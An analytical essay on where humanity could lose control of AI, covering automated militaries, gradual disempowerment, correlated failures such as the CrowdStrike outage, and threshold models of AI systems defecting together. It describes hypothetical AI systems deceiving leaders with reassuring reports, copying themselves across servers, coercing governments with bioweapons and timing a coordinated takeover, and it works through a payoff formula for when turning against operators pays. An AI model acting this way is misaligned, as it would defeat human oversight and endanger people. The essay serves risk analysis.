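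However, this scenario does not fully explain how people lose control. A modern army cannot fight without fuel or radios, but it still controls them, and commanders could depend on AI systems in the same way. For control to pass to the AI systems, commanders must also become unable to understand or correct what the systems do. That may be the most important step, and it is missing from the scenario. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that commerce will outrun human comprehension, but they argue mainly that the military cannot do without AI.

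People can also come to a terrible end without an army escaping its commanders. Critch imagines two countries that each set up a system to detect an attack and respond by annihilating the enemy. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, people watch the screens and make the final decision, but they have public instructions to retaliate, and a false warning has the same result. Critch also mentions a slow world war fought with robots that always obey their own side. Both sides reluctantly build more and more of them to kill the enemy's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

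### Whether AI systems would have to seek power

If police and soldiers still obey, a human presumably still commands them. The most thorough criticism of gradual disempowerment, researcher Tom Davidson's admittedly rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), builds on this point. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI systems or leave power with a few people. Ordinary citizens might well lose their influence, but it is much harder to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs.

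Davidson thinks a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, these people can have truthful, superintelligent advisers who tell them that their present course will ruin them. To lose power anyway, they would have to keep competing fiercely despite knowing where it led. They are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but can do better over time by cooperating, and cooperation should not be very hard with so few players. Davidson guesses that, if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

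On this view, the few keep their power because an automated army obeys their orders. Most people lose control as a result of that obedience, not because machines ignore orders.

Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that whether gradual disempowerment requires misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. It does if aligned AI systems are ones that carry out humanity's considered wishes. But if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably, people can lose control to aligned systems. Kulveit expects the AI systems in institutions to serve the institution rather than the person at its head. If a government's systems were loyal to the state in general, its leaders would end up rubber-stamping decisions. Making the systems loyal to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its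 citizens would fight.

Davidson asked in return why leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Armed force makes this question harder to answer, because a president who can have officials arrested and their servers unplugged is not a figurehead. The president is a figurehead only if the police and army also put the institution's procedures ahead of the president's wishes. If the president then ordered them to help him or her regain control, they would decline, perhaps lawfully. So Kulveit's version could include an ignored order, but only if a president tries to break free.

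Kulveit used the British monarchy as an example of formal power that became meaningless. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but now he can do neither. A reader pointed out under the post that kings did not lose their powers peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, a later rebellion drove out James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what had happened to these kings. The reader thought that in the matching story about AI, machines would take some countries by violence and other countries would then surrender without a fight.

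This objection seems largely right, though another reader noted that medieval kings had always needed the support of nobles who could remove them, so they had less to lose than their titles suggested. A threat can remain effective for generations after anyone last carried it out, so even when leaders hand over power peacefully, their decision may depend on what they think would happen if they refused.

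Davidson also doubts that AI systems would spend years serving people imperfectly without plotting against them, as the distinctive scenario requires. During those years, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Systems that are well-meaning enough to help should fix the problem, while systems that secretly sabotage the research are seeking power, which turns the scenario into a more familiar kind of takeover. Davidson allows that some systems might do neither and aim only for a good score on each task, but thinks people would probably notice.

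After making these objections, Davidson tried to write the best possible version of the story. It has about twenty leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that tell them the truth. They adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, for instance that an AI system is entitled to pursue its own preferences sometimes. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to deploy systems that take more than 99 per cent of the value for their own purposes.

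This version has hundreds of elites, many of whom loathe each other. One country's AI system can't confirm that a rival country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting that AI's training data and code, which the rival won't allow for fear of leaks. Handing full military power to AI could make promises binding, but people are still wary of that. So humans keep at least part of their control of the armed forces but still lose nearly all of the future.

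In this version, people don't use force because nobody has attacked them and they aren't going to die. Davidson found it coherent and more convincing than expected, but still thought such large cultural changes unlikely, partly because older generations would no longer die off and make way for new ideas. This version is also a case of relative disempowerment. Davidson found it harder to believe that people would fail to notice and coordinate if they were all about to die.

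Davidson further suggests that people can leave much of this problem until later, because they can study and correct a gradual loss of control as it unfolds, whereas an AI takeover or a coup may be unstoppable once it is visible. The Production Web is a fictional counterexample. People watch the whole process happen, but the sacrifice needed to stop it grows faster than their willingness to make it, until stopping it means civil war.

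### Whether property and law would protect people

People who no longer earn wages can still own capital. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If wages stay higher, governments can tax more than half of that income and give the money to people. AI systems could also invest on their owners' behalf. Because capital is very unequally distributed, Davidson expects some people to become far more powerful than others, but humans would still be in charge.

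Kulveit answered that property and taxes both depend on state enforcement, so people would rely on the state more than before. Davidson replied that property already depends on the state completely. That is true, but a worker who loses their savings can still go back to work. A pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry, and if everyone lives like the pensioner, nobody has anything to fall back on when enforcement fails. Another reply noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so the law kept them from owning some of the most valuable property.

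Shareholders' power over an automated company depends on the police. If the company stops paying them, they can sue and a court can order it to pay, but if it refuses, someone has to seize its money or machines. In a heavily automated state, automated police would do this. If they still act for courts that serve people, ownership is worth a great deal and Davidson is probably right that humans would stay in charge. If they don't, shares give their owners no real control.

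Law can also hinder people who want to regain control. An honest AI adviser might tell its user that people are losing control of the government and that only drastic reform would help. If that reform required breaking the law, a law-following system would have to refuse to help. The law-following AI agents that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose for government are a sensible precaution against a president's coup. But AI systems built this way would also refuse to help citizens overthrow a government that had lawfully stopped serving them.

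## Whether the army is where control is lost

Two people can agree about every event in one of these stories and still disagree about where control was lost, because "where" can mean several things. The same is true of a bank failure. Suppose a bank makes reckless loans for years. One spring its losses grow larger than any rescuer would pay to cover, though nobody outside the bank knows. In the autumn a rumour spreads, customers queue to withdraw their money, and the bank closes. The reckless lending was the cause, the point of no return came in the spring, and the queue was the visible event. Customers' ability to withdraw their money on demand was a necessary condition for emptying the bank. The best place to act may have been different from all of these, such as a rule that makes banks hold enough capital to survive bad loans.

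The place where people lose control can mean any of these five things. In Christiano's quiet ending, leaders discover they have lost control when the army does not carry out an order, so the ignored order is the visible event. It doesn't follow that the army is where they lost control in any other sense.

Formal definitions of loss of control mostly depend on whether control can be regained. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviewed the literature and found that researchers use the term in quite different ways. It summarises work by Bales, who distinguishes three ways AI systems could disempower people. They could undermine people's ability to get what they want, take over the key role in deciding humanity's future, or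 dominate people by actively exercising power over them, which is the only one of the three that clearly involves force.

### The argument under Christiano's post

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that the post's wording misled readers into believing that no robot army seizes control in it. Dylan Matthews had just written a Vox article about the post that described people becoming irrelevant and machines becoming very good at persuasion. As Shulman understood the scenario, AI systems end up controlling or creating military power and take everything from humanity, which by then could not fight back even if united.

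Christiano agreed that the article had misread the post, and said that controlling the military was a central example of "influence" in the post. But Christiano did not want to emphasise the robot army, saying "it doesn't really matter whether there is a literal robot army" because people are in trouble either way. Christiano thought people would probably fail before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war. Talk of armies might also make unity and stability look like a solution when they would only delay the problem.

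Shulman accepted that AI systems could use other powerful tools, and could act sooner against a divided humanity. But in every version AI ends up controlling "the means of coercive force", and Shulman thought readers needed to be told this to understand how the story ends. Christiano's interest in how people get onto the bad path may have obscured where it leads. Christiano conceded the point about the ending and called the post's phrase about lots of obvious destruction an understatement, but thought the line about military leaders whose order is ignored still seemed accurate.

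Much of this disagreement comes from using "locus" in different senses. Christiano was writing about the cause of losing control and the best place to act, and he described the period before any robot army as the last moments when people could have done something. In his account, a robot takeover might follow about a year later, but a sensible observer would blame the earlier point when everything got out of hand. Shulman was writing about the state people end up in and what makes it permanent.

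Christiano imagined a middle period, which might look brief to an onlooker, in which AI systems don't kill people or tamper with cameras, but people are losing the ability to steer society. Shulman disagreed, because he thought such a period would be unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had lost the power to reverse it, they would go on to lose nearly everything, so on his view a loss matters mainly if people can't undo it.

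Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that armies were important even in the part of the post about influence-seeking systems. Kosoy could easily imagine a takeover that worked mostly through persuasion and manipulation, with killing people as an afterthought. Any fighting might be mostly "humans against humans".

Shulman's 2023 interview with Patel contains something like a reply. Patel suggested that AI could destroy a country's morale with propaganda, and Shulman answered that people resist persuasion quite well, so propaganda would be one tool among several. But Shulman also expected human factions to do much of the subjugating. The precedent was the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs were local people, whom the Spanish later subjugated as well. In a story like this, the decisive army is human and obeys its officers.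 This fits Hume's view of power, since whoever shapes soldiers' opinions can control an army without building robots.

About a year after the post appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo went back to it for examples of influence-seeking systems and found it vague. Ngo asked whether AI systems would have to control militaries for a correlated automation failure to be irrecoverable, or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough. Nobody in the thread answered, and Ngo came away thinking the scenario was less likely. Shulman and Christiano had mostly not addressed such necessary conditions.

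### Where the trouble starts

The army is unlikely to be the cause of people losing control of AI. As Shulman explained in the interview with Patel, an AI system that is piloting robots to shoot people must already have done many things its trainers would have punished, so the software controls on it must have failed before any weapon was fired.

Most other accounts also start with how developers build AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main published threat models, and those it lists largely concern training and power-seeking. In one, training on human feedback encourages a system to exploit flaws in how people reward it, form goals its developers did not intend, and seek power to reach them. These faults are not specific to military systems, and a hospital could buy a system that has them just as an army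 could.

Armed conflict could still help cause loss of control by putting people in a hurry, even if the army's own weapons never disobey. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars other than those between great powers might make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems, lead them to give those systems riskier powers, and make it harder to detect and correct bad behaviour. The paper calls this the most speculative of its hypotheses, because there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects loss of control. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it matches the arms race in Shulman's story.

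Christiano and Shulman give much the same answer about what goes wrong first, and it isn't the army. The point of no return is less clear. Shulman said people can lose the game when the software controls fail, but also said that they could still physically destroy the servers at that stage. This remains possible until the AI systems have infrastructure that survives without people, or control human society. The case for the military's importance depends on the period before then, when people can still destroy the servers but may not know they need to.

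### Why obedient forces might keep other losses reversible

Everything people might delegate to AI depends on physical things, such as buildings, servers and power lines. People with weapons can enter the buildings, cut the power and put someone else in charge. As long as people command armed forces that obey them, they can in principle take back any other institution, however badly they have lost control of it. If the forces stop obeying, nobody can make the other institutions comply. Unlike the loss of the banks or the newspapers, the loss of the army would therefore be the point of no return, even if all its causes lay elsewhere.

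In its favour, this argument explains why even peaceful stories have to address force, as Critch's does with well-defended factories and the prospect of civil war. It also fits a criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which argues that stories of gradual decline leave out revolt, although disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues mention a violent outcome only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI will hold off any revolution. If Jedlička is right, even their story requires that the public not control coercive power. The forces need not disobey their leaders, but they must obey someone other than the people who want to change course.

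But even if the army obeys them, people can reverse a loss of control only if they know they need to, are willing to, and would survive doing so.

If the army shuts down a country's AI systems, the country's survival depends on how long it can live without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has food and fuel for 60 days and would need 200 days to get its farms, refineries and waterworks running by hand. If the army seizes and shuts down every data centre on the first day, people will start to starve in the third month. If the country had kept enough trained staff and old equipment to restart in 40 days, the shutdown would bring a few hard weeks and then a recovery. Soldiers can guard and ration the stores, but they can't shorten the 200 days by much. The army may not last that long either, since its fuel and spare parts come from the economy it has shut down.

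A defender of the argument can reply that a government facing extinction would accept almost any harm from a shutdown. That is reasonable if some people would survive the shutdown and everybody would otherwise die. The reply is much weaker in milder cases, where people have lost their say but live comfortably. Jedlička also expects an "AI-loyalist" bloc of groups that depend on the AI economy for their living and defend it. Soldiers sent to close a data centre might then face a crowd of people who benefit from it, including their own relatives.

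Some systems would also be hard to seize. AI models already run in many data centres, and according to a recent Vox article about work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, a rogue AI could copy itself to every server it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. An army that can hold a building would not be much use against copies in thousands of buildings, some of them abroad.

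Deception is a different problem, because it leaves the army's strength intact. In Shulman's story, the software controls have failed, but leaders keep receiving reassuring reports and see no reason to use the soldiers who still obey them. As long as the forces are human, leaders who found out that the controls had failed could still act, so deception alone does not make the loss of control permanent. It does give the AI systems time to make it permanent by other means, such as getting the leaders to automate the army.

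Leaders who know something is wrong may still not know whom to attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played a committee of senior US national security officials. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the committee had to recommend a response to the president. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was a rogue AI, because it had spread so widely. That spread was part of the scenario, so the exercise does not show how likely it is.

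A government's unwillingness to act may be the hardest of these problems to solve. In the story by Hendrycks and colleagues, no AI system has threatened anybody, but a government won't disarm because a rival would gain from it. In the interview with Patel, Shulman said that an AI system could threaten a government directly. If it had shown that it could kill most people with a bioweapon, the government might not dare to bomb its servers. Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing all its power. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between certain death now and promises of good treatment that might be true. The AI system could also threaten leaders individually, since it might have hacked enough devices to know where they were.

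An AI system with a bioweapon has coercive power even without an army. Shulman's broader phrase from 2019 fits this case better than the picture of a robot army does, because AI systems can hold the means of coercive force while human generals still command every soldier and tank. Protecting the army's chain of command would therefore leave other ways to lose control.

### What people could undo in four simplified cases

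A simple example makes Ngo's question about militaries and infrastructure easier to answer. Suppose either people or AI systems run a country's armed forces, and either people or AI systems run its economy. Suppose also that the AI systems have stopped serving people in whatever they run, that people know this and are willing to act, and that the people in the other half still cooperate with one another.

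| | People run the economy | AI systems run the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **People run the forces** | Almost everything: they switch off the faulty systems and work more slowly | Whatever they can restart before their reserves run out |
| **AI systems run the forces** | Possibly a good deal, by withholding fuel, parts and power, at a high cost in lives | Almost nothing without help from outside |

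The top left case is the easy one because people still have the weapons and know how to live without AI systems. Those systems may have given bad advice or corrupted records, and the repairs may be expensive.

When AI systems run only the economy, as in Critch's stories, the army can occupy the factories but can't run them. The invented country with 60 days of reserves is an example. This situation may not last, because a robot industry can also serve as an army. While a government waits to build up its reserves, the factories may start making weapons.

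When AI systems run only the police and military, the situation looks more like rule by an occupying army. The machines have the weapons, but people generate the electricity, refine the fuel and make the spare parts. The machines can shoot workers who refuse, but they can't shoot very many without cutting off their own supplies, so people have something to bargain with. Shulman made a related point about weapons of mass destruction. Rogue AI systems could use these freely without ruining themselves only once they had enough protected equipment to rebuild industry without people, which would take either a very large stock of equipment or much more advanced technology.

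People could stay in this position for a long time and suffer terribly. Some would probably work for the machines in return for safety, as people have done under human occupiers. Still, people would not have lost for good, and a force that had to keep its workers alive could not ignore them completely.

In the last case, nobody inside the country has any leverage. Help might come from abroad, since countries may not all automate in the same way or fail together. In the 2019 comments on *What failure looks like*, Shulman imagined a world where AI systems and their robot armies have taken over the United States and China, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remain under human control. Jedlička expects countries with different institutions to follow different paths, and criticises gradual stories for assuming a fairly uniform one.

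At least in this simplified country, the answer to Ngo is that people may be able to regain control after losing either the forces or the economy, but not after losing both. Their last chance ends when they lose the second. If the country automates its economy first and keeps human soldiers, that happens when machines replace the soldiers. If it automates the army first, it happens when the machines no longer need human workers in power stations and repair shops.

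In some cases, people lose control before the army is automated. If AI systems run the economy and a country's reserves would run out before people could restart production without AI, they have already passed the point of no return, even though their soldiers are still human and loyal. Automating the army afterwards only makes the loss more obvious. The army can be the point of no return only if AI systems take over the economy first and people can still live without that economy for a while.

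The example assumes that the automated systems have already stopped serving people. If the software controls still work, a country in the bottom right case can recover by giving an order. Shulman stressed these controls so heavily because a country gives up the protection of human soldiers and workers as it automates, and once everything is automated, the controls are the only protection left.

It also shows why the best place to act need not be the point of no return. A country could preserve its options by keeping farms and waterworks that people can run by hand, even though this would not change its armed forces. Similarly, participants in the exercise that Smith and colleagues describe asked for more resilient infrastructure, faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

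A government would need to notice a loss of control inside its armed forces in time. Fujimoto and Benz warn that human control of military AI may shrink in steps so small that nobody detects them before people have ceded their authority. They want researchers to define gradual disempowerment formally, find its tipping points, and look for it with methods like those used to forecast trends. They also suggest studying which mental tasks people still do better than AI models, so that forces can assign those tasks to people. These are research proposals that a commander could not use yet.

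### What surveys of researchers show

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 people in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

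Two of the scenarios came from *What failure looks like*. In one, AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and in the other, influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically. The remaining three were a single superintelligent system taking over the world, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and "other" got 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three of the options 10 per cent or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

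The survey is a useful record of what specialists thought in 2020, but it offers little evidence on whether control is lost in the army. Its description of influence-seeking systems covers both cascading failures and machines that ignore orders, so a respondent who expected power grids to collapse and one who expected robot soldiers to disobey would have chosen the same option. The survey explicitly mentions weapons only in the war scenario, where people use them deliberately.

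Later studies addressed different questions. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, the most common story of disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI, while some interviewees stressed gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms. Neither study establishes how common these views are among AI researchers in general.

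In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The five risks they rated most severe included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power. On average, they put the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 per cent if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

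These ratings show that many experts worry about AI and armed force, but mostly about people using AI as a weapon. Saeri and colleagues defined the weapons and cyberattacks category as harm that requires a person to use AI in this way. An army that acted for itself would fit better under dangerous capabilities, a category that also includes accidents and many kinds of misuse. The experts also named national security as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance. Nobody asked them whether people would lose control of the armed forces before or after losing control of everything else, or whether people could recover from one loss without recovering from the other.

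## Why separate systems might fail at the same time

Christiano's term "correlated automation failure" does not explain why many systems would fail in the same period. One possible cause is common-cause failure, where several systems share a component, a supplier, a model or a flaw. Another is a cascade, where one failure creates conditions that the next system can't handle. A third is coordinated defection, where AI systems turn against their operators because each expects the others to do so. These causes call for different precautions and leave power in different hands.

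### A flaw that many systems share

Nuclear plant operators install spare pumps and sensors so that the failure of any one doesn't matter. The spares help much less if one mistake can disable all of them, and the nuclear industry has led the study of how often that happens.

In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause of failure into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a design error. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several items to that fault, such as the same software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. For example, two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because somebody calibrated both wrongly. In an automated army, one AI model running in every vehicle would be a coupling factor.

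The most common way to put numbers on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failure rate λ of each component into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In the model, a shared cause always makes every component fail.

Suppose a government has five automated forces, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing when leaders call on it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Now suppose a tenth of each force's failures are shared by all five. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The chance that all five fail independently is now 0.009⁵, which is too small to matter. So the government is about ten million times as likely to lose all five forces at once, although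 each force is as reliable as before. Testing the forces one at a time would not reveal the difference.

A sixth force would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. The government would do better to reduce β:

| Fraction of failures that are shared (β) | Chance that all five forces fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | About 1 in 330 |
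| 100% | 1 in 100 |

The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of β from 0.5 to 10 per cent, depending on the equipment and the precautions. An older checklist goes up to 30 per cent for the worst designs. These values come largely from expert judgement about industrial equipment and may be far too low for AI. If five forces run copies of one AI model and all receive the same misleading input, they could be close to the bottom row. But the β model assumes that a shared flaw disables every force, which can exaggerate the danger, because a real flaw might disable only three of the five.

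Shared causes can also disable safety checks. Dung and Mai (2025) apply this to AI alignment. Every alignment technique fails under some conditions, so researchers increasingly combine several, hoping that one will work when another fails. The more correlated the techniques' failures are, the less this helps. If an army inspects its drones with a monitor built on the same model that flies them, the monitor may miss the faults it is meant to catch.

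### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, one flawed file from CrowdStrike, whose security software many large organisations run, disabled computers in airports, banks and hospitals around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached about 8.5 million Windows devices in those 78 minutes. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

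CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. The software compares activity on a computer with patterns of known attacks, which the company updates several times a day. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that filled them in supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the last field, which matches any value. Then one of the July patterns required the software to check the last field. The software tried to read the missing 21st value, and Windows crashed.

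Several checks had missed the error. The test patterns also had a wildcard in the last field, so the tests never covered a pattern that required a specific value there. The program that validated new patterns was written on the assumption that the code would supply all 21 values. And CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike issued a correction in little more than an hour, but computers that kept crashing couldn't easily download it. *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike’s outage so devastating* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the security chief of a New York law firm, who said staff had to walk to every computer, restart it in Safe Mode and delete a file. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* told users that some machines might recover after as many as 15 to 20 restarts, if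 they stayed online long enough to download the fix. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and released a tool, described in *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices*, that let staff start a computer from separate media and automated the manual steps. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines running the software were online again.

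People managed this repair because they could walk up to the machines, still had working computers to prepare it on, and the broken machines did nothing to stop them. Repairing several thousand armed drones scattered across a battlefield would be harder, even if the drones were merely broken.

An army would also find it hard to avoid installing untested updates on every machine at once, the practice that made the outage so large. The security staff Goldman interviewed knew that untested updates were risky, but new attacks appear so quickly that they could not test several updates a day. An army whose enemy keeps changing tactics has at least as good a reason to update every drone at once.

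### One failure that leads to the next

Reliability engineers usually exclude cascading failures from the common-cause category. The systems in a cascade fail because they depend on one another, and they can come from different makers and share no flaw.

Suppose an army has five radio relays that share 100 units of traffic equally, and each can carry at most 24. If one breaks, the other four have to carry 25 each, so they all fail. If each could carry 26, the other four would keep working while an engineer replaced the broken one. Whether the army loses one relay or all its communications therefore depends on a small difference in spare capacity.

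AI systems with plenty of capacity can also fail because conditions are unfamiliar, as in the cascade in *What failure looks like*. Suppose a country's train-scheduling software breaks down. The army's supply system was trained on years of punctual deliveries, so it wrongly treats the missing deliveries as a fall in demand and orders less fuel. Drone units then have to ration fuel and fly missions unlike any in their training. Some attack the wrong targets, even though each of these systems might have passed all its makers' tests.

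Buying the trains, the supply system and the drones from different companies would not have prevented this. Another way of delivering fuel that did not depend on the software would have helped. In *A Rubicon*, an essay on cybersecurity, Geer compares stopping a cascade to stopping a forest fire, which requires ground cleared in advance. Geer wants societies to preserve manual methods, even inefficient ones, because unlike software they rarely share ways of failing. To do this, an army would have to pay dispatchers and drivers every year, even though it hopes never to need them.

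### Who holds power after a breakdown

If all five automated forces stop working, neither the government nor the AI systems can use them to make anyone obey, so the breakdown by itself does not transfer power to AI. Coercive power then belongs to whoever still has a working force, which might be a regiment with rifles, a neighbouring country or an armed gang.

A simultaneous failure can kill a great many people. At Christiano's 2023 talk on takeover, an audience member said that a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed now. Christiano found that plausible but did not think claims of this kind were very striking. He thought the striking claim was that AI systems might want to take over.

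A shared flaw can give power to whoever exploits it. Geer argues that spare copies protect against random faults but increase the risk from deliberate opponents, because every copy has the same weakness. An intruder who finds a way into one of five identical forces can get into the other four the same way. That intruder could be a foreign agency, or an AI system, as in Shulman's story of robots built with hidden vulnerabilities.

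A cascade could also leave AI systems in charge if it disabled people's defences but spared systems with aims of their own, as happens in Christiano's story. Ordinary brittleness might explain the destruction in that story, but not why the surviving systems refuse to serve people.

### When turning depends on what others do

In the talk, Christiano explained how well-behaved AI systems might all turn against people around the same time. While people are firmly in control, a system that tries to seize the computers it runs on will fail, because people will correct the problem and other AI systems will oppose or report the attempt. So even a system that would like to take over behaves well. Once AI systems could succeed by acting together, each has a reason to turn against people if it expects the others to do so, and a reason to keep behaving well if it doesn't.

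Suppose staying loyal is worth zero to a system. If it turns and enough others join, it gains G. If it turns and too few join, it loses L, perhaps because people shut it down or retrain it. Let p be the chance that enough others join. On average, turning is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

This is greater than zero when pG + pL is greater than L, so turning pays if

**p > L / (G + L)**

With G at 1 and L at 9, p has to be above 0.9, so the system has to be almost sure that the others will turn too. A war could lower that threshold. Christiano argued that a war would make it harder for people to detect and respond to problems, and would give cover to strange behaviour. A system might then lose much less from a failed attempt. If L fell from 9 to 1, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A system that puts p at 0.7 would lose 2 on average by turning in peacetime but gain 0.4 by turning in the war,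 even with the same goals and the same estimate of p.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure G or L for an AI system. The condition also applies only when G is positive. If G is zero or negative, a system gains nothing by turning, however many others join. Making AI systems that don't want to take over is therefore a more complete solution than deterring them.

Systems that would gain from rebelling together will each do what they expect the others to do. They could all stay loyal or all rebel, and both outcomes are stable because each confirms the expectation that led to it. Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup. Real coups and mutinies can show how far soldiers act on such expectations. A force of AI systems could obey for years and then stop because its systems' expectations of each other changed, without any change in what they want.

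The chance p also depends on how many others a system needs. If it needs ten, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining, then p is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it needs only two, p is 0.81. This is why Christiano thought human control would be fairly stable while a takeover is very hard, and extremely unstable once it is easy. Armed systems are especially important in this account because a takeover that includes a few of them may need far fewer systems in total.

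Copies of one model would not decide independently. A copy about to turn against its operators has good reason to expect other copies in the same position to do the same. Using one model in separate systems can therefore cause them to fail together and also make it easier for them to coordinate a defection.

### How a defection could spread

Separate systems could join the same takeover without acting at the same instant or agreeing on a plan beforehand. Christiano imagined that a few would start behaving strangely because they thought a takeover would probably succeed. This would make success look more likely to other systems, some of which would join. The systems might also tell one another that it was time to act.

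The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of spread among people in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. At that number, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold plays the same role as L/(G + L), but it is a number of people instead of a probability.

Granovetter's best-known example is a possible riot among 100 people. Each person joins once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 throws a stone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by somebody with threshold 2, the first person still throws a stone but nobody follows,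 even though the average threshold has risen by only a hundredth.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that everyone joins only if, for every number *n* from 0 to 99, more than *n* people have thresholds of *n* or lower. The second crowd doesn't meet this condition at 1, because only one person has a threshold of 0 or 1.

It is hard to judge an automated force by its record of obedience. A hundred obedient systems might all be loyal, or ninety-nine might be ready to join the first one that turns against its operators. Testing each system alone would not distinguish these cases, because a system that joins only after others have turned would pass. To expose such a system, testers would have to convince it that the others had already turned, and it might suspect a trick.

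Macy and Evtushenko also add chance to the model. In Granovetter's version, people act exactly when the number of others acting reaches their threshold, but in these simulations they occasionally act too early or fail to act when they should. They found that a little of this randomness can carry a cascade past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it, and can even start one in a group that has no natural instigator. These effects become much stronger as the group grows.

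An automated army might work in a similar way. Other systems could mistake a drone that malfunctions and fires on its own side for the first defector, so an accident could start a defection that no system was willing to start. But these are models of crowds, and Granovetter's original work included no empirical test. The models also show that a cascade can stop if systems can't see what distant systems are doing, because the ones that would join next may never learn that a defection has begun. An army could use this by restricting communication between its units, though it would then fight less well.

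### Whether powerful systems would take the risk

In the 2019 comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make catastrophes less likely. He compared them to the world's leaders. Humanity might be unable to recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but Ngo argued that this is unlikely unless they could make commitments to one another that would still bind them afterwards.

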